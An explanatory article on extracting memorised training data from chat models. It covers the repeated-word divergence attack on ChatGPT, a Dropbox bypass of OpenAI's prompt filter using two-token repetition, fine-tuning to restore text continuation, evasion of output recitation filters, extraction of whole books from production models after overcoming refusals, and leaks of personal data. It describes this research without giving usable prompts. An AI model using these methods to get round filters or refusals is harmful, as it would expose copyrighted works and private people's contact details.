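|---|---|---|
| Exact completion | 3.5% | 75% |
| Exact or nearly exact completion | about 7.5% | 84% |

A completion counted as nearly exact if it differed from the original by no more than about five tokens. Even with this allowance, the chat model failed on more than 90% of the passages, although it had already written out all of them in response to a different prompt.

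The sibling model's score also helps show where the text came from. OpenAI probably tuned the two models on different data, yet both had memorized most of the same passages. The models must therefore have learned these passages during the earlier stage of training on web text, and later tuning had not erased them. This answers the question left open by the 0.02% rate, since it shows that alignment had changed how the chat model responded to ordinary prompts but left much of the memorized text in its weights.

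An auditor who had run the prefix test only on the chat model would have found 35 of 1,000 memorized passages. The test would have missed the other 965, so the model would have appeared to have memorized very little. The result would still have accurately described how the model responds when a user supplies the start of a document.

An auditor with access to the sibling model would have found 750 of the same passages, missing a quarter of them but still seeing clear evidence of memorization. The difference would be proportionally just as large in a test on random training text, where most passages are not memorized. If a model had memorized 1% of its training data, a test that detects 3.5% of memorized passages would give a rate of 0.035%, while one that detects 75% would give 0.75%, close to the true rate.

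These detection rates apply only roughly to other text. The researchers tested only the longest passages that the divergence attack had already extracted, and memorized passages that the attack missed might be easier or harder to complete. The list also contained some near-duplicates, so the test had fewer than 1,000 independent cases. These limitations could not plausibly explain the difference between 3.5% and 75% on identical passages.

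A high score for the sibling model would also have given the auditor only part of the answer. A developer could accept that the underlying model had memorized a great deal of text but argue that alignment keeps that text from the public, which is part of its purpose. The prefix test cannot show whether alignment succeeds at this, because some other prompt might get around it. The divergence attack showed that alignment had failed to do this in gpt-3.5-turbo, but only because the researchers happened to find a prompt that worked.

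In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report a similar contrast for a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released both with and without chat training. They measured how much of several copyrighted books each version reproduced. The base model reproduced a lot, while the chat-trained version scored close to what they would expect without memorization.

Their measure is open to serious objections. It counts matches as short as five words, and their main experiments prompted models with detailed plot summaries that can contain phrases from the book. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) argues that both choices could inflate the results, making the study's estimates of how much of a book a model has memorized invalid. Cooper, who also worked on the ChatGPT attack, still agrees that aligned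 chatbots tend not to output training data under standard tests. Short matches and phrases repeated from the summaries would tend to raise the scores of both versions of Llama, so they do not easily explain a large gap between the two. But the retest on ChatGPT is stronger evidence, because it required 50 matching tokens and used passages that the chat model had already reproduced.

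## Attacks on production models after the first fix

OpenAI responded to the divergence attack by blocking the prompts that caused it. Around the time the attack became public in November 2023, OpenAI began rejecting prompts that repeated a single token many times, according to Breitenbach and Wood, who work on security at Dropbox. ChatGPT also began to flag requests to repeat a word "forever" as violations of its terms of service, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. OpenAI's written usage policies, last updated in March 2023, did not restrict such requests, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why*. When Business Insider asked ChatGPT for the reason, the reply listed technical limitations, practicality and user experience. This is poor evidence of why OpenAI introduced the restrictions, because a chatbot generates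 explanations of its own restrictions the same way it generates any other text.

### The gap in the filter

The filter blocked prompts that repeated a single token, as Nasr and colleagues' had. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood found that it let through prompts that repeated a two-token string. One such prompt made GPT-3.5 reproduce the documentation for jq, and another made GPT-4 output twelve verses of the Book of Genesis.

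The verses closely but not exactly matched the 2016 text of one English translation, and they did not appear every time. Since the Bible is all over the web, this result is weak evidence of whether GPT-4 would reveal rarer text. But it shows that GPT-4 could also diverge into memorized text, and that a filter built to stop this attack had missed a slight variation of it.

The filter also did little to stop the model from repeating itself in its output. Breitenbach and Wood used an eight-token request to ask GPT-4 to repeat two words forever, and it wrote more than 10,700 tokens before the connection timed out. The output they saved contained only the two words, but the model had also produced most of the repetitions itself in the original attack.

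Dropbox reported its findings on January 24, 2024. By January 29, OpenAI was also blocking repeated strings of several tokens, and it set a time limit on long requests.

### Exploits and vulnerabilities

The researchers who discovered the divergence attack had expected a fix of this kind to be incomplete. They borrowed a distinction from computer security between a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system, and an exploit, which is a particular way of taking advantage of it. For example, a badly written website might pass whatever visitors type straight to its database, so that one could type a command that deletes the customer records. Blocking any input that contains the words of that command would stop the exploit, but the website would still pass other commands to the database.

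The repeated-word prompt exploited a vulnerability in ChatGPT, which had memorized a lot of text and could stop behaving like a chatbot when given unusual input. Filtering prompts does not change the model's weights, so it cannot remove memorized text. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI had patched their particular attack but that the general problem of divergence remained.

If the researchers were right, a completely different exploit should also extract memorized text from the same models. They found one that used OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

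### Fine-tuning a chatbot to continue text

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on new examples. OpenAI sells this as a service in which a customer uploads example prompts and responses, and OpenAI trains a private version of the model on them. Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples to try to make it go back to continuing a user's text instead of answering it. Each example's prompt was the first few tokens of a document, and its response was the whole document.

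The researchers fine-tuned models on two sets of examples, one of documents from the Pile and the other of passages they had already extracted with the divergence attack. They gave each fine-tuned model 1,000 prompts, each made of five random tokens from Wikipedia. They counted the output tokens that belonged to 50-token matches with their nine-terabyte collection of web text, excluding matches that also occurred in the fine-tuning examples.

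| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on Pile documents | Fine-tuned on extracted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 0.00% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

After fine-tuning on extracted passages, gpt-3.5-turbo produced a copied passage in response to nearly a quarter of the prompts. Fine-tuning cost $3 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $30 for GPT-4, which OpenAI let Nasr and colleagues fine-tune under a limited arrangement. Their divergence attack had not worked on GPT-4, so fine-tuning was the more general of their two methods.

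The copied text cannot have come from the fine-tuning examples, because the researchers excluded anything that appeared in them. The models must have memorized it in earlier training and kept it through chat training. The retest of 1,000 passages supported the same conclusion for gpt-3.5-turbo, and this second method extends it to GPT-4.

The percentages measure how readily a model outputs memorized text and are a poor guide to how much it has memorized. The fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo had a far higher rate than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which scored 2.48% on the same prompts without that fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned only on memorized passages has probably learned to favour such text, which would also explain why the Pile documents had a weaker effect.

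The base Llama 2 model had a rate of 4.11%, so fine-tuning restored only about a third of the original rate. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the chat model contains more memorized text that is hard to extract, but chat training could also have erased some of it. The experiment shows that a substantial amount of memorized text remains in the weights after chat training, but not whether all of it does.

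### Asking for a particular document

The divergence attack did not let an attacker choose which text to extract. A model that continues text can be given the opening of a chosen document, so the researchers used a similar method to test whether they could extract specific passages. They fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo to continue longer prompts, then tested it on passages from the divergence attack that they had left out of the fine-tuning data. The model completed the next 50 tokens exactly for more than 75% of these passages. Before fine-tuning, the chat model had done so for 3.5% of the 1,000 longest passages from the same attack.

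They also tried excerpts from published books and a set of highly toxic web text, without knowing whether OpenAI had trained on any of it. The fine-tuned model reproduced at least 50 tokens for about 4% of these samples and at least 75 tokens for 2.5%. The rate for text in the training data must be at least as high, since some samples may not have been in it. GPT-4 reproduced more of the samples than gpt-3.5-turbo and also completed parts of several *New York Times* articles.

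The book prompts averaged 315 tokens, so an attacker would already have needed about a page of the book. This makes the method more useful for checking whether a model has memorized a known document than for discovering an unknown one.

Cooper points out that fine-tuning changes the model, so the extracted text does not come from the version the public uses. A developer could fairly say that its chatbot had not revealed anything, but it also sells the fine-tuning service. A filter on repeated words does not stop this attack, because the prompts contain no repetition. Nasr and colleagues expected it to be harder to patch than the repeated-word attack without significant changes to the service.

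### A weak result on Gemini 1.5 Pro

The researchers had much less success with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, on which they tried only the divergence attack. The model diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts. Only 0.35% of the tokens in the divergent outputs belonged to text that matched the web collection, and the matches came from 23 documents. The whole attack cost $113, or nearly $5 per document, compared with less than a cent per passage for ChatGPT.

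This could mean that Gemini 1.5 Pro had memorized less than gpt-3.5-turbo. Or the attack may have depended on something specific to gpt-3.5-turbo, since it also extracted very little from open models that had memorized plenty. Google's own divergence test extracted similarly little from the Gemini 2.5 models, but a different kind of attack, described below, extracted most of a novel from one of them.

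### Fine-tuning on plot summaries

In 2026, Liu and colleagues used fine-tuning to try to extract whole books. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, as a writing assistant might. Then they gave each model summaries of passages from books outside the fine-tuning data and compared the output with the real text.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words from any of the 81 test books. After fine-tuning, the longest exact run in the study was over 460 words. This happened even when all fine-tuning examples came from novels by Haruki Murakami and the test books were by other authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had a similar effect in a test on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Screening customers' fine-tuning examples for copyrighted text would therefore not prevent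 this.

The study's headline figure of up to 85–90% of a book reproduced is much less reliable. It counts every match of at least five words across 100 attempts at each passage. Cooper objected that the study did not report how long the matches were. The current text reports the lengths, and they largely support the objection. In the tests across authors, 76.6% of the words counted as copied were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of more than 50. Since the average score was about 49%, matches of more than 50 words cover roughly 3% of a typical test book.

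The score can rise without longer exact copies. In one of the study's controls, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer-generated stories. Its score for *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, while its longest exact run stayed at 18 words.

For some books, though, the long matches alone cover much of the text. In the output of the fine-tuned GPT-4o, they cover 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*. Cooper agrees that these long matches are extraction. The summaries cannot explain them, because a description of the plot doesn't supply the exact wording of passages hundreds of words long.

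The method is not a practical way to get a free book, because the user must already have a copy to produce the summaries and to tell the copied fragments from the invented text around them. Cooper estimates that generating the text for the 81 books with GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500.

### Filters on a model's output

A developer can also check a model's output for copied training data before the user receives it. This defence is more general than blocking prompts because it works whatever made the model produce the text. The amount of memorized text it stops depends on what the developer counts as a copy.

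Suppose a filter blocks any output with 50 consecutive tokens that match a protected text, and a model reproduces a 200-token passage but changes every fortieth token. The output is 97.5% identical to the original, but its longest exact run is 39 tokens, so the filter allows it. A shorter limit would catch this copy, but one that is too short would also block original writing that happens to match older text.

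Measurements on open models suggest that such near-copies are common. About 45% of the memorized Wikipedia passages that Cooper and colleagues found in OLMo 2 were only near-copies. They did not run a filter, so this share is an estimate of what a filter for exact 50-token matches would miss. Google's test of Gemma 3 implies an even higher share.

Google filters Gemini's output. When the filter blocks a response, the user receives an empty reply with a code for "recitation". Liu and colleagues report that the reply also names the book, and they saw this with more than ten titles, including Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*. The filter reduced copying of *Sapiens*, but the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro still output passages of more than 50 words that matched the book word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Together, these passages covered 41.6% of the book.

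Liu and colleagues infer from the filter that Google keeps copies of these books in the system that runs Gemini. Google must keep some record to compare outputs with, but that record could be coded fragments that nobody could read as a book, so the filter does not prove that Google stores the full text there.

### Whole books from four production models

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether someone could extract a long work from a commercial model without fine-tuning the model. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract 13 books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They published the results in January 2026.

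The researchers gave the model the start of the book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If the reply was close enough to the real text, they kept asking for more until the model refused, reached an ending or used up its allotted requests. Everything after the opening had to come from the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied when asked directly, but the researchers had to overcome refusals by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

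#### How they scored the output

To allow for small slips in a long copy, the researchers used a score they call near-verbatim recall, which is the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in long, nearly exact blocks. They calculated it in three steps:

1. A program finds runs of words that occur in both the book and the output, in the same order.
2. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards any block shorter than 20 words.
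3. It joins the remaining blocks if they are no more than ten words apart, and discards any that are still shorter than 100 words.

The program joins blocks only if the gaps between them in the book and in the output are similar in length. The score is the number of matching words in the remaining blocks, divided by the number of words in the book.

Suppose a story has 1,000 words. A model reproduces a 150-word passage with only the 81st word wrong, and later reproduces another 60 words exactly. The program first finds matching runs of 80, 69 and 60 words. It joins the first two into a block with 149 matching words, since only one word separates them. The 60-word run is too far away to join and too short to count by itself, so the score is 149 ÷ 1,000, or 14.9%, although the model copied 209 words.

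The score is deliberately strict. The 100-word minimum is more than twice the length of the usual 50-token match, and text the model outputs in the wrong order may not count. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and none of the models could continue its opening.

#### Results for one Harry Potter novel

The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs cover only the requests to continue.

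| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block (words) | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |

The longest block came from a model that had not refused the request. It had more than 9,000 words, compared with several hundred for the longest passage in the 2023 attack on ChatGPT.

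Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of three other books: *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The copies had flaws, including long repeated passages. Claude had at first refused to continue these books, so its refusals did not indicate whether it had memorized them.

The 4.0% figure for GPT-4.1 is a poor estimate of how much of the book the model had memorized. The model reproduced about 3,200 words, then output a statement that the first chapter had ended and stopped. The researchers extracted more text when they restarted from the opening of each chapter and retried after refusals. This required supplying more of the book, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the second shows that the first was low partly because the model had refused to continue.

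Each figure in the table comes from a single run, and Ahmed and colleagues chose different settings for each model to extract as much as they could. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they tried nine combinations of two settings on this novel and used the one with the highest score. The figures therefore don't show which models memorize more or resist extraction better, and the researchers decline to compare the models. A fair comparison would need many more runs under the same conditions.

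#### Results for the other books

Most experiments scored 10% or less. No model could continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance by Courtney Milan. The researchers had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized extensively, so a random selection would probably score lower.

A low percentage can still be a lot of text when the book is long. Grok 3 scored 1.3% on *A Game of Thrones*, which is about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 scored zero on the same book. It produced a version of the opening scene with the same characters and events but different wording, which the researchers did not count as extraction.

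Extracting text from Gemini 2.5 Pro usually cost less than a dollar per book, while runs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cost more than $100. The higher price is a deterrent for someone who only wants to read a novel, since buying one costs much less. It is a weaker deterrent for someone who wants a short text that is not on sale anywhere, although this study tested only books.

### Models released since

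In December 2025, three months after the researchers notified the four companies, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. By then, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface.

A short search found no published extraction results for production models released since the study appeared in January 2026. Newer models may have memorized less, or they may only refuse more reliably, and the outside evidence does not show which.

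## Evidence from user conversations and lawsuits

Attacks on production models show what someone can extract by trying, but not how often copied text reaches people who use a chatbot for ordinary purposes. The best evidence on that question favours the developers, and it comes from copyright lawsuits that news publishers and authors brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. The court in those cases made OpenAI hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

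### Twenty-four copies in 20 million conversations

OpenAI's expert searched those conversations for the articles at issue in the publishers' lawsuits and found 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is about one in 830,000 conversations, or 0.00012%. OpenAI repeated the figure in a brief of October 23, 2026, summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

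The publishers' experts ran separate analyses. The table shows the rates that OpenAI attributes to them and what each rate would mean for larger numbers of conversations.

| Expert working for | Share with a verbatim copy | Equivalent in 20 million | Equivalent in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 24 | 1,200 |
| *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* group | 0.00011% | 22 | 1,100 |
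| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 | 200 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 | 80 |
| *The Intercept* | 0.000002% | 0.4 | 20 |

The publishers' experts had a strong incentive to find more copies than OpenAI's expert did, but they found no more. Each expert probably searched only for the works of the publisher that hired them, which would explain why the smaller publishers have lower rates.

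The rates in the last two rows do not correspond to whole numbers of conversations in a sample of 20 million, so those experts must have searched different logs or counted something other than conversations. They may have searched a set of 88 million older conversations that OpenAI also had to produce. Seven copies in 88 million would give the first rate and two would give the second, but this is a guess from the arithmetic.

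OpenAI gives two figures for the longest copy, 29 words and 43 words, apparently from different analyses. Fifty tokens are about 38 words, so a 29-word copy would normally fail the 50-token test. At least one expert therefore accepted shorter matches than researchers usually do, and still found very few. OpenAI does not give a minimum match length for its own count of 24, or say whether a passage with one altered word would qualify.

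Even the publishers had expected relevant conversations to be rare. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' expert, who estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample would be relevant. That would be 200 to 1,200 conversations, or 8 to 50 times the number of verbatim copies that OpenAI's expert found. However, "relevant" covers more than verbatim copying.

The figure of 1,200 per billion conversations is based on only 24 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 770 to 1,800. Even a rate this low can produce many copies. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it has over a billion users a week. If each of them had one conversation a week, and current models copied as often as those in the sample, about 62,000 conversations a year would contain text copied from these publishers' articles. Most of the copies would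 probably be no longer than a sentence or two.

### What the experts were looking for

The experts searched for particular works, so the rate does not measure the share of conversations in which ChatGPT copied training text of any kind. If the model reproduced a software licence, a Wikipedia paragraph or a stranger's contact details, the search would miss it unless the same words appeared in one of the publishers' articles.

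Searching for more works would produce a higher rate. OpenAI's separate brief against the authors, also titled *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), reports that at most 0.00007% of conversation logs contained text from their books, typically a few dozen words. If the two rates come from comparable logs and no conversation contained both kinds of text, the combined rate would be 0.00019%. Nobody has published a count for everything in the training data.

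GitHub's study of Copilot suggests that the scope of a search can greatly affect the measured rate. GitHub compared suggestions with all the Python code used in training, and its final rate of 0.009% is about 75 times OpenAI's rate for news articles. This isn't an estimate for ChatGPT, because code is more repetitive than prose and code suggestions differ from conversations.

The news articles are also an unusual part of the training data. The publishers count 10.8 million of them, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. Over 95% of the *Times* articles date from before OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds from before 1981. OpenAI calls them "old news" and argues that nobody reads ChatGPT in place of them. But their age also makes matches less likely, because few people ask a chatbot about a news report from the 1970s, and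 a model is less likely to memorize an article that few other websites have copied.

Other features of the logs could make the count too high or too low. ChatGPT can search the web, so it may copy a sentence from a page it has just retrieved. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining regurgitation* that such text looks identical to text from the weights. A user may also paste in an article and ask for a quotation. Any such cases among the 24 would not be evidence of memorization.

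Filters reduce the amount of copied text that appears in user conversations. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the 88 million older conversations, which date from before the company introduced a filter against regurgitation. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) describes the order. The sample of 20 million probably includes many conversations from after the filter was introduced. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for copies of articles. A low count of copied passages may therefore mean that the safeguards work, that the models memorized little, or that few people asked for copies.

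### Prompting for the articles directly

OpenAI's expert also ran tests in which every prompt concerned one of the articles. In one test, he asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. This is good evidence that asking about an old news story rarely produces a copy of it.

Finding no copies among 710 articles is weaker evidence about all 10.8 million. It is statistically compatible with a true share of copied articles of up to about 0.4%, or some 45,000 articles. The test also used about 96 outputs per article, so it would probably miss a passage that a model produces once in 200 tries.

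The expert then tried to force regurgitation of 19 articles, one from each of the publishers' news outlets. He sent more than 9,400 prompts, or about 500 per article, and recovered an average of 2.3% of their text. OpenAI says no ordinary user would think of these techniques.

Experts for the *Times*, the *Daily News* group and Ziff Davis made a much larger attempt, with over 250 million prompts. They used models that OpenAI does not offer to the public and settings available only to software developers. They recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the three groups' articles and, within those articles, less than 4.4% of the text on average. In a 1,000-word article, 4.4% is 44 words, a little more than a 50-token match.

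Multiplying the two percentages gives about 0.1% of all the text, if the affected articles were of typical length. That is surprisingly low compared with the 2.3% that OpenAI's own expert recovered. The number of prompts per article may explain part of the gap, because 250 million prompts spread evenly over 10.8 million articles is only about 23 each. The two sides may also have counted matches differently, and a single well-memorized article among the expert's 19 could account for most of the 2.3%.

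Like other attacks, these tests set only a minimum on how much the models had memorized, and the averages are a poor guide to individual articles. With a ceiling of 2.6%, up to about 280,000 articles could be affected, and some could have yielded far more than 4.4% of their text.

Books yielded more. Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026) reports that the authors' expert extracted 437 verbatim passages from 43 of 212 books, about a fifth. That is an average of ten passages per affected book, though the amount of text depends on the passages' length. By contrast, logs from Microsoft's Copilot assistant contained no copies from 202 titles.

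Outsiders usually have to infer what a model was trained on, but in the authors' case OpenAI acknowledges that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from Library Genesis, a pirate library. It states that it used no downloads from there for the other models in the case. If so, a book passage that GPT-4 reproduced would have come from another source, such as a different copy of the book or a quotation on a website.

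### Why both sets of results can be true

The share of conversations that contain a copied article is the product of two numbers:

share with a copy = share in which the user asks for something that could produce one × share of those in which the model outputs it.

A count from the logs doesn't show how readily a model outputs a text on request, because the count also depends on how often users ask for it. As a hypothetical example, if one conversation in 100,000 includes a request for the text of one of these articles, and the model copies some of it 12% of the time, then copying occurs in 0.00012% of all conversations. That overall rate would be the same if one conversation in 1,000 included such a request and the model copied some of the text 0.12% of the time, although the model is 100 times as likely to copy text in response to a request in the first case.

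An adversarial test removes the first factor, because every prompt is an attempt to extract something. This makes it much better evidence of what the weights contain. The log counts are better evidence of how often readers get copied articles and whether ChatGPT replaces a newspaper subscription.

The log counts are poor evidence of whether an attacker could recover private or copyrighted text. A single attacker can extract thousands of passages and barely change a rate calculated over millions of ordinary conversations.

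The sample might not contain such an attacker. It consists of conversations in the consumer version of ChatGPT, while Nasr and colleagues paid to query gpt-3.5-turbo, which is how software developers use OpenAI's models. The experts had no sample of that traffic.

### The dispute over the logs

The publishers argue that the 20 million conversations are not a fair sample. On July 9, 2026, they asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it handled the evidence, in The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026). What follows is their allegation, and the public version of the motion blacks out much of the testimony behind it.

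OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no efficient way to search its training data, and in May 2025 that it had no system for searching large sets of conversations for particular content. The publishers allege that both statements were false. They rely on an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, who testified for the company in April 2026. By their account, he admitted that OpenAI already had search tools and more than 80 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had assembled these for an internal effort called Project Giraffe, which tested for regurgitation.

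If this is accurate, OpenAI had run its own tests by mid-2023, months before it publicly called regurgitation "a rare bug" without giving a rate. The results might support or contradict that description.

The publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations, some after Judge Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve such data. They had asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, but accepted 20 million because OpenAI said a larger sample would be too burdensome. OpenAI then replaced over a million of the sampled conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers put the replacements at 10% of the sample, although the 731,402 make up only 3.7%.

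These substitutions probably had little effect on the count of verbatim copies. For the true total to be 240 instead of 24, the missing tenth would have to contain copies at about 90 times the rate of the rest. Deleted conversations may differ from others, for instance if people who tried to get around a paywall tended to delete those conversations, but a difference that large would be surprising. The publishers complain specifically that the substitutions removed conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved web pages, and such conversations have little bearing on memorization.

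The redactions are a more serious problem for the count. OpenAI first delivered the sample with over 19 billion redactions that an AI tool had applied, and Judge Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say that many remained, including some that covered their own names and web addresses. News articles contain many names, and replacing one in the middle of a copied sentence breaks the match. Experts on both sides would then miss the same copies, so their agreement does not rule out an undercount.

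OpenAI has said the redactions are necessary to protect its users. In August, it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that the sanctions motion mischaracterized events and treated routine practices in a large lawsuit as misconduct.

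The court had already criticised OpenAI on some of these points. It found that objections during Monaco's earlier testimony had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, and ordered him to testify again. But in March 2026, Judge Wang put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions.

In the July motion, the publishers ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. They also ask it to treat as established that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation of their work, or would have if OpenAI had preserved and produced them properly. Such a finding would be a penalty for withholding evidence. It would settle the point for the lawsuit but would not measure how often ChatGPT copies articles.

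### Whether weights contain a copy

Courts have also begun to consider whether a model that has memorized a work legally contains a copy of it. OpenAI says that a model "does not store any particular excerpt of training data during pretraining", because training only makes small adjustments to its weights. This describes the procedure accurately, but millions of small adjustments can still leave the model able to reproduce a passage.

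The Munich Regional Court held on November 11, 2025, that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its output, and that the output also infringed copyright. The case was brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers. The Munich court is a court of first instance, so a higher court could still overturn the ruling.

A British court reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, also in 2025. It held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The two decisions apply different national laws to different kinds of model, so both could be correct.

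When *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* appeared in 2026, no US court had addressed whether a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it. Some had rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data, but that claim doesn't depend on whether the model memorized any particular work. The article predicts that, under current law, US courts will likely find a copy in the weights only if the work is straightforward to extract. Cooper and Mark Lemley, who co-wrote the article, consider that outcome unsatisfying as policy. Lemley, a law professor, previously represented defendants in several of the AI copyright cases it discusses.

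Under such a test, a court could readily find a copy of a *Harry Potter* novel in the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, which generated nearly all of the book when given its first few words. A passage that would take 10²¹ attempts to extract would not count as a copy. The news articles also look like poor candidates on average, since the publishers' experts needed 250 million prompts to recover fragments of a small share of them.

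Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a harder case because researchers extracted nearly all of the same novel from it, but only after overcoming its refusals. If a court judged the difficulty of extraction by the finished product, stronger refusals or a better filter could change the court's conclusion even if the weights stayed the same. If it judged by the weights alone, it would need tests of the model without those safeguards, like the ones the publishers' experts ran on OpenAI's non-public models.

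The New York lawsuits may not establish how much of the works at issue OpenAI's models memorized. As of November 11, Judge Sidney Stein had not decided the parties' September motions for judgment without a trial, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The main issue in those motions is whether training on the works was fair use, which the court could decide without determining the extent of memorization. OpenAI contends that any claim that a particular output copies an article would need a separate analysis.

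## Personal data in the extracted text

GPT-2 and ChatGPT also output people's names, addresses and telephone numbers. These details come under data-protection law rather than copyright, which protects the articles and books in these lawsuits. Published counts of these details differ because researchers searched for different things and did not always check whether a detail was real.

### Names and contact details from GPT-2

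Carlini and colleagues sorted their 604 memorized passages from GPT-2 by hand. Of these, 46 named individuals, not counting people in the news, and 15 contained pseudonyms. Contact details, such as a telephone number, an email address or a social media account, appeared in 32 passages, half for businesses and half for private individuals. Some passages fit more than one category, so these counts can't be added together.

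The most sensitive passage contained one person's full name, postal address, email address, telephone number and fax number, all of them correct. The researchers told this person and got permission to publish the example with the details partly hidden. Another passage contained the usernames of six people in an online chat that appeared in only one training document. Much of the sensitive text came from websites known for hosting such material. One of them, the text-sharing site Pastebin, was the 12th most common source in GPT-2's training data.

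The researchers read only 0.3% of their samples and found sixteen passages with private individuals' contact details. They chose the samples they read for signs of memorization, so the count can't be scaled up to the rest.

### Two rates for ChatGPT

Nasr and colleagues automated the search in their 2023 preprint, which examined 15,000 ChatGPT outputs. They used text patterns to find telephone and fax numbers, email addresses and postal addresses, and a language model to find details that such patterns miss, including names, birthdays, social media accounts and email addresses written like "sam AT gmail DOT com". They counted a detail as real if it appeared in their nine-terabyte collection of web text.

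By this method, 16.9% of the outputs, or about 2,500, contained memorized personal data. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal data, 85.8% contained real details, so about one output in five appeared to contain personal data (16.9% ÷ 0.858 ≈ 19.7%).

In the peer-reviewed version, Nasr and colleagues report that 1,455 of 15,309 outputs (9.5%) contained a phone number or email address. This figure measures something different from the earlier one, so it is not a correction.

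| | Preprint (2023) | Peer-reviewed version (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Details counted | Telephone and fax numbers, email and postal addresses, names, birthdays, social media accounts, web addresses | Telephone numbers and email addresses |
| How the researchers found them | Text patterns and a language model | Text patterns only |
| Checked against web text | Yes | Not reported |
| Share of outputs | 16.9% | 9.5% |

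The preprint's method would count an output containing a real person's name and birthday, but not one containing a telephone number that the model made up. The later method would do the opposite. Its shorter list of personal details lowers the 2025 rate, while not checking whether the details are real raises it. Since the 2025 rate is lower than the preprint's, the shorter list probably had the larger effect.

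The preprint's check is also weaker than it sounds, because a common name will occur somewhere in nine terabytes of text whether or not the model copied it. A search of the same collection confirmed only 14% of the 494 hand-checked outputs as memorized. An output with memorized personal data is partly memorized, so the 16.9% reported for such outputs should not exceed that 14% if the samples were similar and the tests equally strict. The lookup probably counted many short details that were not part of any 50-token match. Some of these will be real leaks that the 50-token test misses, and others will be coincidences.

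The researchers may also have classed some real details as invented, because the collection lacked about half of the copied text that they could find with Google.

Both rates describe outputs from an attack, so they don't measure how many people were affected or how often personal data appears in ordinary use. The preprint mentions the personal information of dozens of individuals, far fewer than 2,500. Many of the outputs presumably contained a company's number, a web address or details of someone already counted.

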